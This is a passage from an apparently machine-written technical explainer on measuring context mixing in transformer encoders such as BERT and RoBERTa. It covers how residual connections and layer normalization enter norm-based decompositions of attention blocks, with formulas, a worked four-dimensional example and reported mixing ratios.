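# Residual connections and layer normalization in measures of context mixing in transformers

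## What happens inside an attention block, and what is context mixing?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, which it revises layer by layer. Context mixing is the process by which a token's vector takes in information from other tokens. For example, the vector for "bank" initially contains no information about the surrounding words, but some layers later it does. A measure of context mixing quantifies how much of this information enters at a given layer and which tokens it comes from.

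An attention block first computes a set of weights over the tokens and adds up information from them accordingly. It then adds the token's old vector to the result (the residual connection) and rescales the sum (layer normalization). Attention weights are the obvious place to start when measuring context mixing, but they leave out the last two steps. Most of the work that includes those steps dates from 2020 to 2023 and concerns BERT and its close relatives.

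*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a language model from Google that uses only the encoder half of the transformer from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), almost unchanged. In an encoder, every token can draw on tokens to its left and right, whereas in a decoder, such as a GPT-style model, each token can draw only on those before it. BERT learns largely by filling gaps. The training procedure picks 15% of the tokens, replaces most of those with a mask token, and trains the model to recover the originals. The base version has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 12 attention heads per layer.

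### One token through one layer

When the mask token replaces "do" in "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", a model needs to know that "pictures" is plural to prefer "do" over "does". That word is three positions to the left of the mask, with the singular "Martha" in between. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) uses this example and reports that pre-trained BERT makes the right choice in 96% of such agreement problems. The mask token has the same word embedding in every sentence, so the information that "pictures" is plural must have reached the mask's position from another position.

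Call the position of the missing verb $i$ and its vector on entry to a layer $x_i$. The vectors of all $n$ tokens together form $X$. Each attention head $h$ multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices (and adds a learned bias each time), which yields a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers long in BERT-base. The names come from table lookup. The head compares the query of position $i$ with the key of every position $j$, and retrieves the values in proportion to the match:

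$$\alpha_{i,j}^{(h)} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j}\left(\frac{q_i^{(h)} \cdot k_j^{(h)}}{\sqrt{64}}\right)$$

Here $\alpha_{i,j}^{(h)}$ is token $i$'s attention weight on token $j$ in head $h$. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, so each token's weights in a given head are positive and add up to one. The dot products are divided by the square root because they tend to be large when vectors have many entries, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where gradients nearly vanish.

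The head then adds up the value vectors, each times its weight. Twelve heads give twelve lists of 64 numbers, which end to end make 768 again, and a last matrix, the output projection $W_O$, blends them. Since matrix multiplication is linear, one can just as well give each head its own slice of $W_O$ and add the results, which makes the later analysis much easier:

$$\text{ATTN}(x_i, X) = \sum_{h=1}^{12} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{i,j}^{(h)} \left(x_j W_V^{(h)} + b_V^{(h)}\right) W_O^{(h)}$$

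$W_V^{(h)}$ and $b_V^{(h)}$ are the matrix and bias that produce the values in head $h$, and $W_O^{(h)}$ is that head's slice of the output projection.

That is multi-head attention, and most diagrams of attention stop there. The layer does not. It adds $x_i$, unchanged, to the output of attention, and passes the sum through a layer normalization, LN1. In the notation of Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, the whole of it reads

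$$\tilde{x}_i = \text{LN}\big(\text{ATTN}(x_i, X) + x_i\big), \qquad \text{LN}(y) = \frac{y - m(y)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ is the new vector of token $i$, $y$ stands for whatever vector goes into the normalization, $m(y)$ and $s(y)$ are the mean and the standard deviation of its 768 entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors of the same length, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Attention, the residual connection around it and LN1 make up the attention block. The route by which $x_i$ reaches the sum untouched is the residual path.

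A feed-forward network follows the attention block. It widens the vector from 768 to 3,072 numbers with a linear map, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and uses a second linear map to return to 768. A second residual connection adds $\tilde{x}_i$ to the network's output, and a second layer normalization, LN2, normalizes the sum. The result is the input to the next encoder layer, which repeats the same steps with different learned parameters.

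### Only attention moves information between positions

In all of these formulas, the index $j$ appears only in the sum inside ATTN. The residual connection adds $x_i$ only to position $i$. Layer normalization computes its mean and standard deviation over the entries of a single vector, so it uses nothing from other positions. The feed-forward network, as Vaswani and colleagues specify, runs on each position separately, with the same weights at every position. Without attention, the mask token's vector would pass through all twelve layers of BERT without receiving any information from "pictures".

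Attention isn't necessarily the only step worth measuring. The other steps bring in nothing from other tokens, but each can change how much of the context that attention brought in remains visible in the output. When the residual connection adds $x_i$ to the attention output, a long $x_i$ can outweigh a short attention output. In layer normalization, dividing by $s(y)$ scales all entries equally and preserves their proportions, but $\gamma$ scales each of the 768 entries by its own factor. If the context sits mostly in entries with a small $\gamma$, LN1 will shrink it relative to the token's own vector. The feed-forward network is nonlinear and may amplify some directions and suppress others. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) reports that feed-forward networks, together with their residual connections and normalizations, alter how context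 shows up in the output in both masked models like BERT and left-to-right models.

Context mixing is a property of a single layer's output, and attention weights are an intermediate quantity in computing that output. By layer 7, $x_i$ already contains whatever the first six layers mixed into it, so attributing something to the token's own vector at layer 7 is different from attributing it to the original word.

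### Post-norm and pre-norm

BERT normalizes after the residual addition, an arrangement that goes by the name of post-norm. Most newer models are pre-norm: they normalize the input of each sublayer and leave the residual path alone. With $F$ for the sublayer, either attention or the feed-forward network, the two are

$$\text{post-norm: } x' = \text{LN}(x + F(x)) \qquad\qquad \text{pre-norm: } x' = x + F(\text{LN}(x))$$

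and a pre-norm model applies one more normalization at the very end, before it predicts anything.

The switch from post-norm to pre-norm had to do with training, not interpretability. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved for a simplified model that post-norm produces large gradients near the output layer at the start of training, which is why post-norm models need a warm-up phase with very small learning rates. On a German-to-English translation task, their post-norm model scored about 34 BLEU (a standard measure of overlap with reference translations) with warm-up and 8.45 without it. Pre-norm models trained well without warm-up. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) ran hundreds of training configurations on models of 4 to 134 million parameters and still found post-norm harder to tune than pre-norm.

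*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) describes pre-norm as the default in modern language models, citing GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA. But it proposes a post-norm design with a strengthened residual path that trains at more than 1,000 layers. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 use a hybrid that normalizes both the input and the output of each sublayer, according to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025).

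Context mixing depends on the state of $x_i$ when it is added to the output of attention. Chen and Wei point out that both designs feed normalized vectors into the sublayer but differ in the shortcut. In BERT, $x_i$ comes from the previous layer's LN2 (or, in the first layer, from the normalized embeddings), so the learned $\gamma$ and $\beta$ bound its length. In a pre-norm model, $x_i$ is the running total of everything earlier layers added, at its original scale, and it can grow a great deal with depth. A proportion between context and residual path measured in BERT therefore need not hold in a pre-norm model.

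### What attention-only studies read off the weights

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) is a good and unusually careful example of analysis based only on attention weights. The researchers fed 1,000 Wikipedia segments to BERT-base and collected the weights of all 144 heads, on the view that a weight governs how "important" a token is for the next representation of the current one.

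They took two kinds of information from the weights. First, for each word, they treated the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction of a grammatical relation. Some heads are very accurate by this measure. Head 10 in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40% for the best fixed-distance rule. Second, they measured how heads distribute attention across tokens. Most heads put little weight on the current token. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention goes to the separator, a token that BERT's input format places after each stretch of text. The separator occurs twice in a segment of up to 128 tokens, so an even spread would give it about 1/64 of the attention.

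Attention weights can correctly rank the tokens a head attends to even if their sizes mean little. Clark and colleagues themselves had trouble interpreting the sizes. They computed how strongly BERT's predictions would respond to a change in each weight, and found that from layer 5 on, changing the weight on the separator would have almost no effect. Their explanation was that heads attend to the separator as a "no-op" when their usual function doesn't apply. But the weights have to add up to one, and a head that places most of its weight on the separator still adds the separator's value vector to the token. The explanation therefore leaves open how attending to the separator can amount to doing nothing.

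### From weights to the lengths of vectors

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) introduced norm-based analysis, which measures how much token $j$ contributes to token $i$ in one head by $\|\alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)\|$ instead of the attention weight $\alpha_{i,j}$ alone. Here $f(x_j) = (x_j W_V + b_V)W_O$ is the value vector after the output projection, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the length (Euclidean norm) of a vector. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.9 and an $f(x)$ of length 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.1 and an $f(x)$ of length 2. The first adds a vector of length 0.09 and the second a vector of length 0.2, so the second contributes more than twice as much with a ninth of the weight. The later method for the whole attention block extends this analysis to the residual connection and LN1.

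In BERT-base, on 992 Wikipedia sequences, the correction mattered most for the separator, whose large weights had looked strange. The separator's vectors are short, which largely cancels the effect of those weights. The rank correlation between weight and vector length is −0.69 for the separator, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This supports the no-op reading of Clark's group, in which the head "attends" to the separator but gets almost nothing from it. Frequent words also have shorter vectors than rare ones (a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and the length of $f(x)$), but the weights are almost unrelated to frequency. The correction is smaller for an ordinary word in an ordinary head, where the length of $f(x)$ typically differs from its average by about 22%.

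A vector's length doesn't fully measure its contribution, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions can largely cancel out. In this form, norm-based analysis also ranks tokens only against one another within the output of attention, so it leaves out $x_i$.

### What the 97% leaves open

Before LN1, the vector of token $i$ is a sum of three parts:

$$\underbrace{\sum_{h}\sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{i,j}^{(h)} f^{(h)}(x_j)}_{\text{from other tokens}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{h}\alpha_{i,i}^{(h)} f^{(h)}(x_i)}_{\text{from attention to itself}} \;+\; \underbrace{x_i}_{\text{residual path}}$$

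Kobayashi and colleagues found in 2021 that in BERT-base, the weights in the first part add up to 97% on average, and those in the second part to the remaining 3%. The third part, $x_i$, is not included in the softmax, so it has no attention weight, and no other weight in the layer measures its size. A token can attend entirely to others and its vector will still barely change if the first part is a tenth as long as $x_i$. If the first part is ten times as long, the old vector will be only a small part of the result. The attention weights would be the same in both cases.

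To find how much of token $i$'s new vector comes from other tokens, one has to compare the lengths of the vector's three parts after LN1 has rescaled them. The attention weights alone are not enough, even when token $i$ attends 97% to other tokens. Length measures how much each part contributes to the vector, which is not quite the same as how much it matters. For example, filling in the mask token in the sentence about Martha requires one fact from "pictures", that the word is plural, and a fairly short vector might be enough to carry that.

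## How can the output of a whole attention block be divided among the input tokens?

Dividing the output of an attention block among the input tokens means writing token $i$'s new vector as a sum of vectors, one for each token in the sentence. This is easy for attention and the residual connection because they only add vectors. But LN1 normalizes the whole sum, and it isn't obvious which part of the normalized vector came from "pictures" and which from "Martha". In 2021, Kobayashi and colleagues showed that LN1's output can also be divided exactly, using a little algebra.

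### Attention and the residual connection are already sums

Take one token $i$ and ask what each token $j$ adds to it. The formula for multi-head attention adds up over heads and over tokens, and the order of addition doesn't matter. Collecting the terms by token gives every other token a single vector, which holds whatever the twelve heads together bring in from it:

$$y_j = \sum_{h=1}^{12} \alpha_{i,j}^{(h)} f^{(h)}(x_j) \qquad (j \neq i)$$

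As before, $f^{(h)}(x_j)$ is the value vector of token $j$ in head $h$ after the output projection. Kobayashi and colleagues had already worked out this multi-head version in 2020.

The sum over heads comes before any measurement of length, so contributions from different heads can cancel. If one head contributes $(1, 0)$ from "pictures" and another contributes $(-1, 0)$, then "pictures" adds nothing to the output of attention, although each head's contribution has length 1. An average of attention weights over heads can't show this cancellation, because the weights are never negative.

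The residual connection adds $x_i$, which goes to token $i$'s own term:

$$y_i = \sum_{h=1}^{12} \alpha_{i,i}^{(h)} f^{(h)}(x_i) + x_i$$

The vector that enters LN1 is then simply $y = \sum_j y_j$, with $j$ running over all tokens including $i$.

### Layer normalization distributes over a sum

LN1 first subtracts the mean of $y$'s entries, $m(y)$. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so this is the same as subtracting from each part its own mean. Multiplying entry by entry by $\gamma$ also distributes over the parts.

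The standard deviation is the awkward step, because the standard deviation of a sum is generally not the sum of the standard deviations. The solution is to leave it whole. For a given $y$, $s(y)$ is just one number, and dividing a sum by a number is the same as dividing each part by it. This gives

$$\text{LN}\Big(\sum_j y_j\Big) = \sum_j g_y(y_j) + \beta, \qquad g_y(y_j) = \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma$$

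which Kobayashi and colleagues call the "distributive law" of layer normalization. Each part loses its own mean, but the divisor is the standard deviation of the whole sum. Dividing each part by its own standard deviation instead would make all parts equally long before $\gamma$, and a token that added next to nothing would look as important as one that dominated the sum.

In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) combine mean subtraction and $\gamma$ into one matrix $L$, so that layer normalization becomes $\frac{1}{s(y)} L y + \beta$. $L$ and $\beta$ are the same for every token and every sentence, so apart from the vector $y$ itself, only the number $s(y)$ varies with the input.

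With the law in hand, the contribution vector of token $j$ to token $i$ is

$$\tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow j} = g_y(y_j), \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \tilde{x}_i = \sum_j \tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow j} + \beta$$

and its length $\|\tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow j}\|$ measures how much token $j$ contributes. Computing the length for every pair of tokens fills an $n \times n$ matrix, the whole-block counterpart of a map of attention weights, in which row $i$ lists where token $i$'s new vector comes from.

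These calculations use only numbers that the model already computes when it processes a sentence, so they take little extra computation. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), whose *GlobEnc* method extends the decomposition to LN2, compared running times with those of token-to-token maps built from gradients. For 256 sentences, the gradient maps took about two hours on their hardware, while all of their weight-based and norm-based maps together took five seconds.

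The same algebra doesn't work for the feed-forward network, because its nonlinearity can't be distributed over a sum. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero. Applied to the sum of 1 and −1 it returns 0, but applied to the two numbers separately it returns 1 and 0, which add up to 1. The attention block is easier to divide in a pre-norm model than in BERT, because the normalization doesn't have to be distributed over a sum and $f^{(h)}$ takes $\text{LN}(x_j)$ in place of $x_j$.

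### The mixing ratio and its five variants

For a single figure per token, Kobayashi and colleagues add up the contribution vectors of all other tokens and compare the length of that sum with the length of the token's own contribution:

$$r_i = \frac{\big\|\sum_{j \neq i} \tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow j}\big\|}{\big\|\sum_{j \neq i} \tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow j}\big\| + \big\|\tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow i}\big\|}$$

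The mixing ratio is 0 if other tokens contribute nothing, 1 if nothing of the token's own vector is left, and 0.5 if the vector from other tokens and the vector from the token itself are equally long.

They call the numerator the mixing effect and $\|\tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow i}\|$ the preserving effect. The name "preserving" slightly overstates what happens to $x_i$. Everything in $\tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow i}$ comes from $x_i$, but only the residual connection passes $x_i$ along unchanged. The term also includes what the token receives by attending to itself, after the value and output matrices have turned $x_i$ into a different vector that may point in a very different direction.

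The same group computed the ratio in five ways to see how each component of the block affects it. In the formulas, let $c_i = \sum_{j \neq i} y_j$ be the context vector before LN1, let $a_i = \sum_h \alpha_{i,i}^{(h)} f^{(h)}(x_i)$ be what token $i$ receives from attending to itself, and let $w_i$ be the total attention weight that token $i$ places on other tokens, averaged over heads. The right-hand column of the table gives the results for a small example that follows it.

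| What the ratio includes | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | $w_i$ | 90% |
| Attention norms | $\dfrac{\lVert c_i \rVert}{\lVert c_i \rVert + \lVert a_i \rVert}$ | 75% |
| Attention weights, with a fixed half for the residual path | $\dfrac{w_i}{2}$ | 45% |
| Norms with the residual path | $\dfrac{\lVert c_i \rVert}{\lVert c_i \rVert + \lVert a_i + x_i \rVert}$ | 21% |
| Norms with the residual path and LN1 | $\dfrac{\lVert g_y(c_i) \rVert}{\lVert g_y(c_i) \rVert + \lVert g_y(a_i + x_i) \rVert}$ | 12% |

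The fixed half comes from Abnar and Zuidema, who in 2020 needed a way to include the residual connection when tracing attention through several layers. They averaged the matrix of attention weights with the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This assumes that half of each token's new vector comes from the residual path, without measuring $x_i$. The resulting ratio is therefore exactly half the attention-weight ratio and can never exceed 50%.

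The other formulas can be compared one component at a time. Including the residual path in attention norms only adds $x_i$ to the token's own term, and the full ratio then adds only LN1. In BERT-base, the average ratio falls from 97% with attention weights to 19% with the whole block.

### A worked example with four entries

Shrink the vectors from 768 entries to four, and suppose there is one attention head and one other token. Token $i$ has the vector $x_i = (2, 0, -2, 0)$. It places a weight of 0.9 on the other token and 0.1 on itself, and the resulting vectors are

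$$c_i = (0,\ 0.6,\ 0,\ -0.6), \qquad a_i = (0.2,\ 0,\ -0.2,\ 0)$$

Context accounts for 90% of what attention collects when measured by attention weights, but 75% when measured by vector length. The context's part, $c_i$, has length 0.85, and token $i$'s own part, $a_i$, has length 0.28. The weights overstate the context's share because the other token's transformed vector is only a third as long as token $i$'s own.

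The residual connection changes the own term to $(2.2, 0, -2.2, 0)$, which has length 3.11. The context vector is unchanged, but its share is now $0.85 / (0.85 + 3.11)$, or 21%. The fixed half would have given 45%, which would be appropriate for a block whose attention output is about as long as $x_i$. Here the attention output has length 0.89 and $x_i$ has length 2.83.

For LN1, let $\gamma = (1, 0.5, 1, 0.5)$ and $\beta = 0$. The sum that enters is $y = (2.2, 0.6, -2.2, -0.6)$. All the vectors in the example have a mean of zero, so subtracting means changes nothing, and $s(y)$ is 1.61. The parts have standard deviations of 1.56 and 0.42, which add up to 1.98, so splitting $s(y)$ between them would indeed have gone wrong. The contribution vectors are

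$$\tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow i} = (1.36,\ 0,\ -1.36,\ 0), \qquad \tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow \text{context}} = (0,\ 0.19,\ 0,\ -0.19)$$

and they add up to the output of LN1, $(1.36, 0.19, -1.36, -0.19)$. Their lengths are 1.93 and 0.26, which makes the mixing ratio 12%.

Since $s(y)$ divides both lengths, it cancels out of the ratio. The entire fall from 21% to 12% comes from $\gamma$, which halves the two entries that contain the context's contribution. With $\gamma = (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1)$, the ratio would have risen to 35%. Layer normalization can therefore reduce or increase mixing, and its effect in a trained model depends on the learned $\gamma$.

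A ratio of 21% also doesn't mean that 21% of the vector is context, because the lengths of vectors add up to the length of their sum only when the vectors point the same way. In the example they are at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem their squared lengths add up instead, and context accounts for 7% of the squared length of $y$.

### What "exact" covers

For a given sentence, the contribution vectors and $\beta$ add up exactly to the output of LN1. The decomposition holds the attention weights and $s(y)$ fixed at their values for that sentence, although both depend on all the tokens when the model runs. With these fixed, the block is linear in the tokens' vectors apart from some constants, and each token's contribution is the result of applying the linear map to its vector.

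In the sentence about Martha, the mask token's vector produces the query that matches "pictures", but the decomposition credits only "pictures" with the information the heads retrieve from it. Similarly, a token that draws attention away from its neighbours gets no credit for reducing their contributions.

So a token's contribution vector doesn't show what the output would be without that token. If we delete the other token from the four-entry example, the softmax gives token $i$ all of its own attention. The self-attention term grows to $(2, 0, -2, 0)$, the sum entering LN1 becomes $(4, 0, -4, 0)$, and LN1 outputs $(1.41, 0, -1.41, 0)$. Subtracting the context contribution from the original output gives $(1.36, 0, -1.36, 0)$ instead. The gap is small here because there are only two tokens and LN1 rescales the result. In a sentence of a hundred tokens, the freed attention could go to other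 words and bring in quite different vectors.

Gradients account for changes in the weights and in $s(y)$, but as Kobayashi and colleagues pointed out in 2020, a plain gradient leaves out the size of the input. If $b = ka$, the gradient of $b$ with respect to $a$ is $k$, however large or small $a$ is. Measuring contribution this way repeats the mistake of reading $\alpha$ without looking at the length of $f(x)$. Modarressi's group avoided this by multiplying the gradients by the input vectors.

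Kobayashi and colleagues set $\beta$ aside because it is the same vector at every position and so belongs to neither the mixing nor the preserving effect. But the 2021 formulas keep the bias in the value vectors, $b_V$, inside $f^{(h)}$, so the decomposition divides it among the tokens in proportion to their attention weights. Because the weights in each head add up to one, $b_V$ adds the same total to the attention output for every sentence. If the value matrix were all zeros, the decomposition would still assign every token a contribution vector, even though the attention output would contain no information about any token. And since BERT-base places nearly all of its attention weight on other tokens, most of this constant would count as context.

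BERT also adds a bias $b_O$ after the output projection, which the 2021 formulas leave out. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, tidied this up. They take both biases out of the tokens' terms, pass them through LN1 as a separate part, and add $\beta$ to that:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \sum_j \tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow j} + g_y\big(b_V W_O + b_O\big) + \beta$$

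Here the $\tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow j}$ no longer contain any bias. This decomposition is also exact, so exactness alone doesn't determine how to divide the output, and two exact decompositions can assign different lengths to the same token's contribution.

### Within one layer, the residual path cannot reorder the other tokens

Since $x_i$ enters only token $i$'s own term, the residual connection changes only the diagonal of the contribution matrix, which holds each token's contribution to itself. If "pictures" contributes more than "Martha" to the mask token according to attention norms, it still does when the residual connection is included. Only the mask token's own rank can change. The residual connection therefore doesn't affect which *other* token contributes most to a given token in a given layer.

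The residual path has an indirect effect through LN1, because $x_i$ is part of $y$ and usually makes $s(y)$ larger. But $s(y)$ divides every entry in row $i$ by the same number, so their order doesn't change. It can affect comparisons down a column, such as whether "pictures" contributes more to the mask token or to "disgust", because each has its own $s(y)$.

Mean subtraction and $\gamma$ can reorder the tokens within a row. Suppose three other tokens add these vectors to token $i$, and $\gamma$ is again $(1, 0.5, 1, 0.5)$:

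| Vector before LN1 | Length before LN1 | Length after mean subtraction and $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5)$ | 1.00 | 0 |
| $(0,\ 0.6,\ 0,\ -0.6)$ | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| $(0.5,\ 0,\ -0.5,\ 0)$ | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The ranking turns upside down. The longest vector vanishes altogether, because all of its entries are equal and subtracting the mean leaves nothing. (Dividing by $s(y)$ would shrink the last column evenly.)

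In a real model, mean subtraction probably has a much smaller effect than this. It removes only the part of a vector that lies along the direction in which all entries are equal, and BERT-base vectors have 768 dimensions. A randomly oriented vector therefore loses on average 1/768 of its squared length. The entries of $\gamma$ are a more plausible source of reordering, since Modarressi and colleagues found that some of BERT's lie at least three standard deviations from the mean.

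Within one layer, the residual path doesn't change the ranking of the other tokens, but it can once an analysis multiplies the matrices of successive layers to trace words through the model. Suppose token $i$ draws mainly on position $a$ in layer 2. How much of the original word at $a$ reaches token $i$ depends on how much of that word stays at $a$ through layer 1, which is a diagonal entry of the layer 1 matrix.

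### Opposed context vectors lower the ratio

The mixing ratio adds the context vectors first and measures the length of the result. By the triangle inequality, that length is at most the sum of the separate lengths:

$$\Big\|\sum_{j \neq i} \tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow j}\Big\| \;\leq\; \sum_{j \neq i} \big\|\tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow j}\big\|$$

The two sides are equal only if all the vectors point the same way. If one token contributes $(0, 0.6, 0, -0.6)$ and another contributes $(0, -0.6, 0, 0.6)$, the summed context and the ratio are zero, even though both tokens have sizeable entries in the matrix.

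The length of a sum of vectors can be much smaller than the sum of their lengths, even when the vectors don't oppose one another. The Wikipedia sequences that Kobayashi's group used average 122 tokens, so a token in a sequence of that length has 121 others as context. Suppose each of those contributes a vector of length 1, all at right angles to one another, and the token's own contribution has length 11. The summed context then has length $\sqrt{121} = 11$, and the mixing ratio is 50%. Adding the separate lengths instead would put the context at 121 out of 132, or 92%. In a map of the individual lengths, the token's diagonal cell would be eleven times as strong as any other cell in its row. The mixing ratio therefore can't be read off such a map, which can look almost diagonal even when the summed context is as large as the token's own contribution.

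Adding the vectors before measuring their size is the sensible way to describe the output, because whatever cancels in the sum isn't in the vector that the next step receives. But a low ratio doesn't imply that the individual tokens had little effect, because if two tokens' contributions oppose each other, removing one token would leave the other's contribution uncancelled.

The ratio also does not depend on the angle between the summed context and the token's own contribution. If the context vector in the four-entry example is changed to $(-0.6, 0, 0.6, 0)$, it points in the opposite direction to the own term $(2.2, 0, -2.2, 0)$, and the mixing ratio is 21%, with or without LN1. But the context only shortens the token's vector, to $(1.6, 0, -1.6, 0)$, and LN1 scales it back up to $(1.41, 0, -1.41, 0)$, the same output it would have produced from the own term alone. This is one reason to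 look at direction as well as length. Ferrando and colleagues keep the decomposition but measure how close each contribution vector is to the block's output instead of how long it is.

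## How far does the residual path outweigh attention in BERT and RoBERTa, and why?

Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) measured an average mixing ratio of 18.8% in BERT-base. At that ratio, a token's own contribution to its new vector is 4.3 times as long as the combined contribution of all other tokens. They also measured five other sizes of BERT and two sizes of RoBERTa, a 2019 model with BERT's architecture but a different training procedure. To check whether the results depended on the random seed, they included 25 copies of BERT-base that another group had trained from different seeds.

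Most of the results come from the 992 Wikipedia sequences of the 2020 study. The researchers selected 15% of the tokens at random and replaced 80% of those with the mask token, as in BERT's training, so about one token in eight was a mask. They then computed the ratio for every token in every layer, in the five ways described above. The averages are:

| What the ratio includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
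|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention norms | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with a fixed half for the residual path | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Norms with the residual path | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Norms with the residual path and LN1 | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The residual path causes nearly all of the fall. Adding $x_i$ to the token's own term lowers BERT-base's ratio from 85.2% to 22.3%, and LN1 lowers it by another 3.5 points. The fixed half that Abnar and Zuidema assumed gives a closer estimate than attention alone, but that estimate is still more than twice the measured ratio.

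The ratio varies widely around these averages. For a single token in a single layer, it ranges from 1.3% to 61.3% in BERT-base and from 1.5% to 73.4% in RoBERTa-base. At the upper end of both ranges, the context contributes more to a token's new representation than the token itself does, but such cases are far from typical.

### Training seed, text and model size

The 25 retrained copies of BERT-base average 17.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points between copies, so the random seed hardly matters. The original BERT-base is just over one point higher, or about three standard deviations, which suggests that details of the training recipe matter a little more than the seed.

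The type of text matters even less. Besides Wikipedia, Kobayashi's group used movie reviews, sentences from ten genres, and news sentences, with average lengths of 25, 39 and 21 tokens. BERT-base's ratios on these were 18.5%, 18.3% and 18.6%, respectively. Attention weights alone make context seem less important in the short news sentences (91.7%) than in the Wikipedia passages (97.1%), but this difference disappears when the residual path is included. It presumably arises because a short sentence has fewer other tokens to attend to.

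Size makes a larger difference. BERT-tiny, which has two layers, has an average ratio of 37.3%, while BERT-large, which has 24, has 14.9%. The models in between make it possible to separate depth from width to some extent:

- BERT-small and BERT-mini both have four layers, but BERT-small's vectors are twice as long (512 numbers against 256). Their ratios are nearly the same, at 27.2% and 26.4%.
- BERT-small and BERT-medium both have vectors of 512 numbers, but BERT-medium has eight layers. Its ratio is 18.7%.

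Depth seems to matter more than width, perhaps because a model with few layers has few opportunities to bring in context and has to bring in more each time. But BERT-medium and BERT-base have almost identical ratios despite having eight and twelve layers, and the pattern reverses in RoBERTa, where the 24-layer version mixes more per layer (19.7%) than the 12-layer version (16.2%).

### Later layers mix less, except into the mask token

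Within a model, the ratio tends to fall from the first layers to the last. The rank correlation between a layer's depth and its average ratio is −0.67 in BERT-base and −0.98 in RoBERTa-base, where −1 would mean that every layer mixes less than the one before. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber reported a similar pattern in 2015 for deep feed-forward networks with learned gates, which passed more of their input through unchanged in later layers. A late layer preserves context as well as the original word, because $x_i$ by then includes information from other words, added by earlier layers.

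The mask token is the exception to the fall in the ratio. In the middle and late layers of BERT-base, its ratio is 19–30%, while the average over all tokens is 15–20%. This makes sense because a mask token has no word of its own to preserve, and the model has to predict the missing word from the surrounding words. The contrast is clearer when the ratio includes the residual path and LN1 than when it covers attention alone. Kobayashi and colleagues also found relatively high ratios for the mask token in the middle and late layers of the other models and on the other datasets.

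Even at 30%, the mask token's own contribution is 2.3 times as long as the context's. The rest of the encoder layer can shift this balance. For example, *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* shows that the feed-forward network in BERT-base's last layer amplifies the contribution of "Tokyo" to the mask token in "Tokyo is the capital of [MASK]".

The pattern is less consistent for the classification token, which starts every input. In BERT-base and the smaller BERTs, the ratio for this token peaks in the last or second-to-last layer. BERT is trained to use the token to predict whether two stretches of text belong together, and Kobayashi's group suggest that the late layers do specialized work for that task. RoBERTa is not trained on the task, and in both RoBERTas the ratio peaks in the first layer. But it also peaks there in BERT-large, which was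 trained on the task, and Kobayashi's group have no explanation for this.

### How much does the value-output map shrink vectors?

The residual connection adds $x_i$ and the attention output with equal weight. If the two vectors were equally long and nearly all of the attention output came from the context, the ratio before LN1 would be about 50%. It is 22.3% in BERT-base, so the context vector must be only about 0.29 times as long as the token's own term ($22.3 / 77.7$).

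Kobayashi and colleagues' first answer is that the value and output matrices shrink the vectors that pass through them. To estimate by how much, they make the simplifying assumption that all heads in a layer use the same attention weights. The heads' separate maps then merge into one:

$$\text{ATTN}(x_i, X) \approx \sum_j \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O$$

Without the bias, which the paper includes by appending an entry of 1 to each vector, $f$ multiplies a vector by the matrix $W_V W_O$, which is $768 \times 768$ in BERT-base. A singular value decomposition splits any such matrix into three steps: an orthogonal transformation (a rotation or reflection), a stretch along 768 perpendicular directions by the singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_{768}$, and a second orthogonal transformation. Only the stretch can change a vector's length.

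Now let $x$ be a random vector whose $d$ entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Its expected squared length is $d$, because each squared entry averages 1. The first transformation leaves this distribution as it was, and the stretch multiplies the $k$-th squared entry by $\sigma_k^2$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 = d, \qquad \mathbb{E}\|f(x)\|^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \sigma_k^2, \qquad \text{expansion rate} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{k} \sigma_k^2}{d}}$$

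The expansion rate is the root mean square of the singular values. A map that scales one direction by 1.2 and another by 0.2 has an expansion rate of 0.86, so it shortens a typical vector even though it lengthens some.

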